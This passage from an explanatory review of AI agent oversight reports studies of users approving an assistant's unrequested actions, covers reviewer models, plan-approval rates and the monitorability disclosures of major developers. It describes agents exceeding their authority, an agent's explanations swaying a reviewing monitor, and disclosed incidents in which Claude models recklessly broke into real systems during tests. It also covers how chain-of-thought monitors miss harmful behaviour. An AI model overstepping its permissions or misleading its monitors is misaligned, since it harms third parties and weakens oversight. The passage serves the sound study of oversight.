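| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
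| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only the actions that people's "ask" rules sent back to them. People who wanted to block a whole category could choose "never" and not see those requests, so the remaining ones probably went to more permissive people. But the third group also did worst across all unrequested actions, including those that its rules allowed or blocked automatically. About 60% of these actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. The difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

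The rules gave weak protection mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left most decisions open. They chose it for most of the rules on private information, although "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones. People personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Few travellers would object to a call confirming their flight, and no real money or data was at stake. But in 56 cases, a person was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they agreed.

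Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and none of Yan's measures of how people felt differed reliably between the groups. Asking people whether they felt in control would therefore have missed the difference in what they let through.

The study also casts doubt on the perfect security scores of Trident and FIDES, which assume that the user rejects every visible attack. But Yan's participants faced an overeager assistant rather than an attacker, and they might have been quicker to refuse an obvious theft.

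### Models that review an agent's actions

Claude Code has an auto mode in which a model makes some of the permission decisions that the developer would otherwise make. It also has fixed rules that allow an action, block it or require Claude Code to ask first. According to Yan, Ji and colleagues stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous prompts and found that automated permission systems missed some cases in which an agent exceeded its authority.

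The designer of such a system must decide whether the reviewing model should read the agent's explanations. An explanation can reveal what a command is for, as the compulsory reasons in EPISTEME often did. But the agent can also use an explanation to persuade the reviewer to approve something it should refuse.

In Yan's second group, the reviewing model saw the user's task, the situation, the request and a neutral description of the action, but not the assistant's side of the conversation. It passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, along with three necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. On these tasks, the model recognized overreach without an explanation, and the failures happened when people made the decision. The test used only 18 scripted actions with clear descriptions, whereas the purpose of a long shell command can be much harder to judge.

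### What approval rates leave out

Records from real use avoid the artificial setting of these experiments. One of the best-known figures is the plan approval rate for HULA, a coding system by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes HULA as letting people refine plans and code within a company's issue tracker. Engineers must approve a plan listing the files to change before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated.

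Both excellent and useless review could produce that figure. Suppose HULA generates 1,000 plans and 100 have serious flaws. Careful engineers might approve 815 sound plans and 5 flawed ones. Careless engineers who approve 82% of plans regardless of quality would approve 738 sound plans and 82 flawed ones. Both groups approve 820 plans, but the careless one approves about 16 times as many flawed plans. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing which plans were flawed, for example by auditing a random sample of approved plans or adding some with known faults.

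Felder and colleagues cite evidence that as people see more code changes written by agents, they approve more of them and leave fewer comments on individual lines. This trend is just as ambiguous, because the reviewers may be getting tired or the agents may be getting better.

Approval records also cannot show what would have happened without the plan. Every task in a deployment may go through the same review, leaving no unreviewed tasks for comparison. The Waypoint study had a small comparison group of 16 implementations without plans. Without that group, the perfect test results of the 32 planned implementations could have looked like evidence that planning worked. A company could learn more by randomly assigning similar low-risk tasks to proceed with or without plan approval, then comparing the defects people find later.

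### Whether written reasoning gave warning of real incidents

Reports of serious incidents contain more detail than approval rates do. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

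An agent can state its reasoning openly and still fail to alert a monitor. If it believes its target is simulated, it could describe an intrusion accurately but present it as a permitted exercise. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite Anthropic's assessment when they warn that biased or rationalizing reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the agent isn't trying to deceive it. The monitor would then have to check the agent's belief about the target, for instance by finding out who owns the system.

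OpenAI was more optimistic about monitoring after a hacking incident that involved its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system, and did so after the incident. Davies and Bearman also note that outside testers have found gaps in what such monitors cover.

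Even complete records of these incidents would show only how often reasoning gave a warning before harm. Researchers would also need the reasoning from similar runs that ended harmlessly to learn how useful the warning is. If agents write the same things in ordinary security tests, a monitor that flags such reasoning would raise constant false alarms.

### What developers disclose about monitorability

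Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. The audit covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and uses five indicators:

- Access: can qualified outsiders read the model's raw reasoning and check relevant details of its architecture?
- Naturalness: is the reasoning legible?
- Faithfulness: does the reasoning reflect the computation behind the answer?
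- Detection: what share of harmful behaviour does the monitoring system miss?
- Uplift: how much better does a monitor perform when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions?

All three companies received full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four. A partial mark usually means a company covered only one kind of task or test, published the result in a research paper instead of the report released with a model, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The marks measure how much the companies disclose, so a company could earn full marks while reporting that its monitors perform badly. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare. Most results come from the companies' own private evaluations.

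The disclosures show that monitoring has become harder for some recent models. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, and said the model can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. The model is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman argue that publishing such results gives companies a reason to protect monitorability, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decrease in monitorability.

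These disclosures concern the reasoning a model writes for itself, but a person using a plan mode reads a plan written for approval. None of the five indicators measures how often such a plan matches the model's later actions, or how often reviewers notice its flaws. A company could report both figures by testing its plan mode on tasks with known faults.
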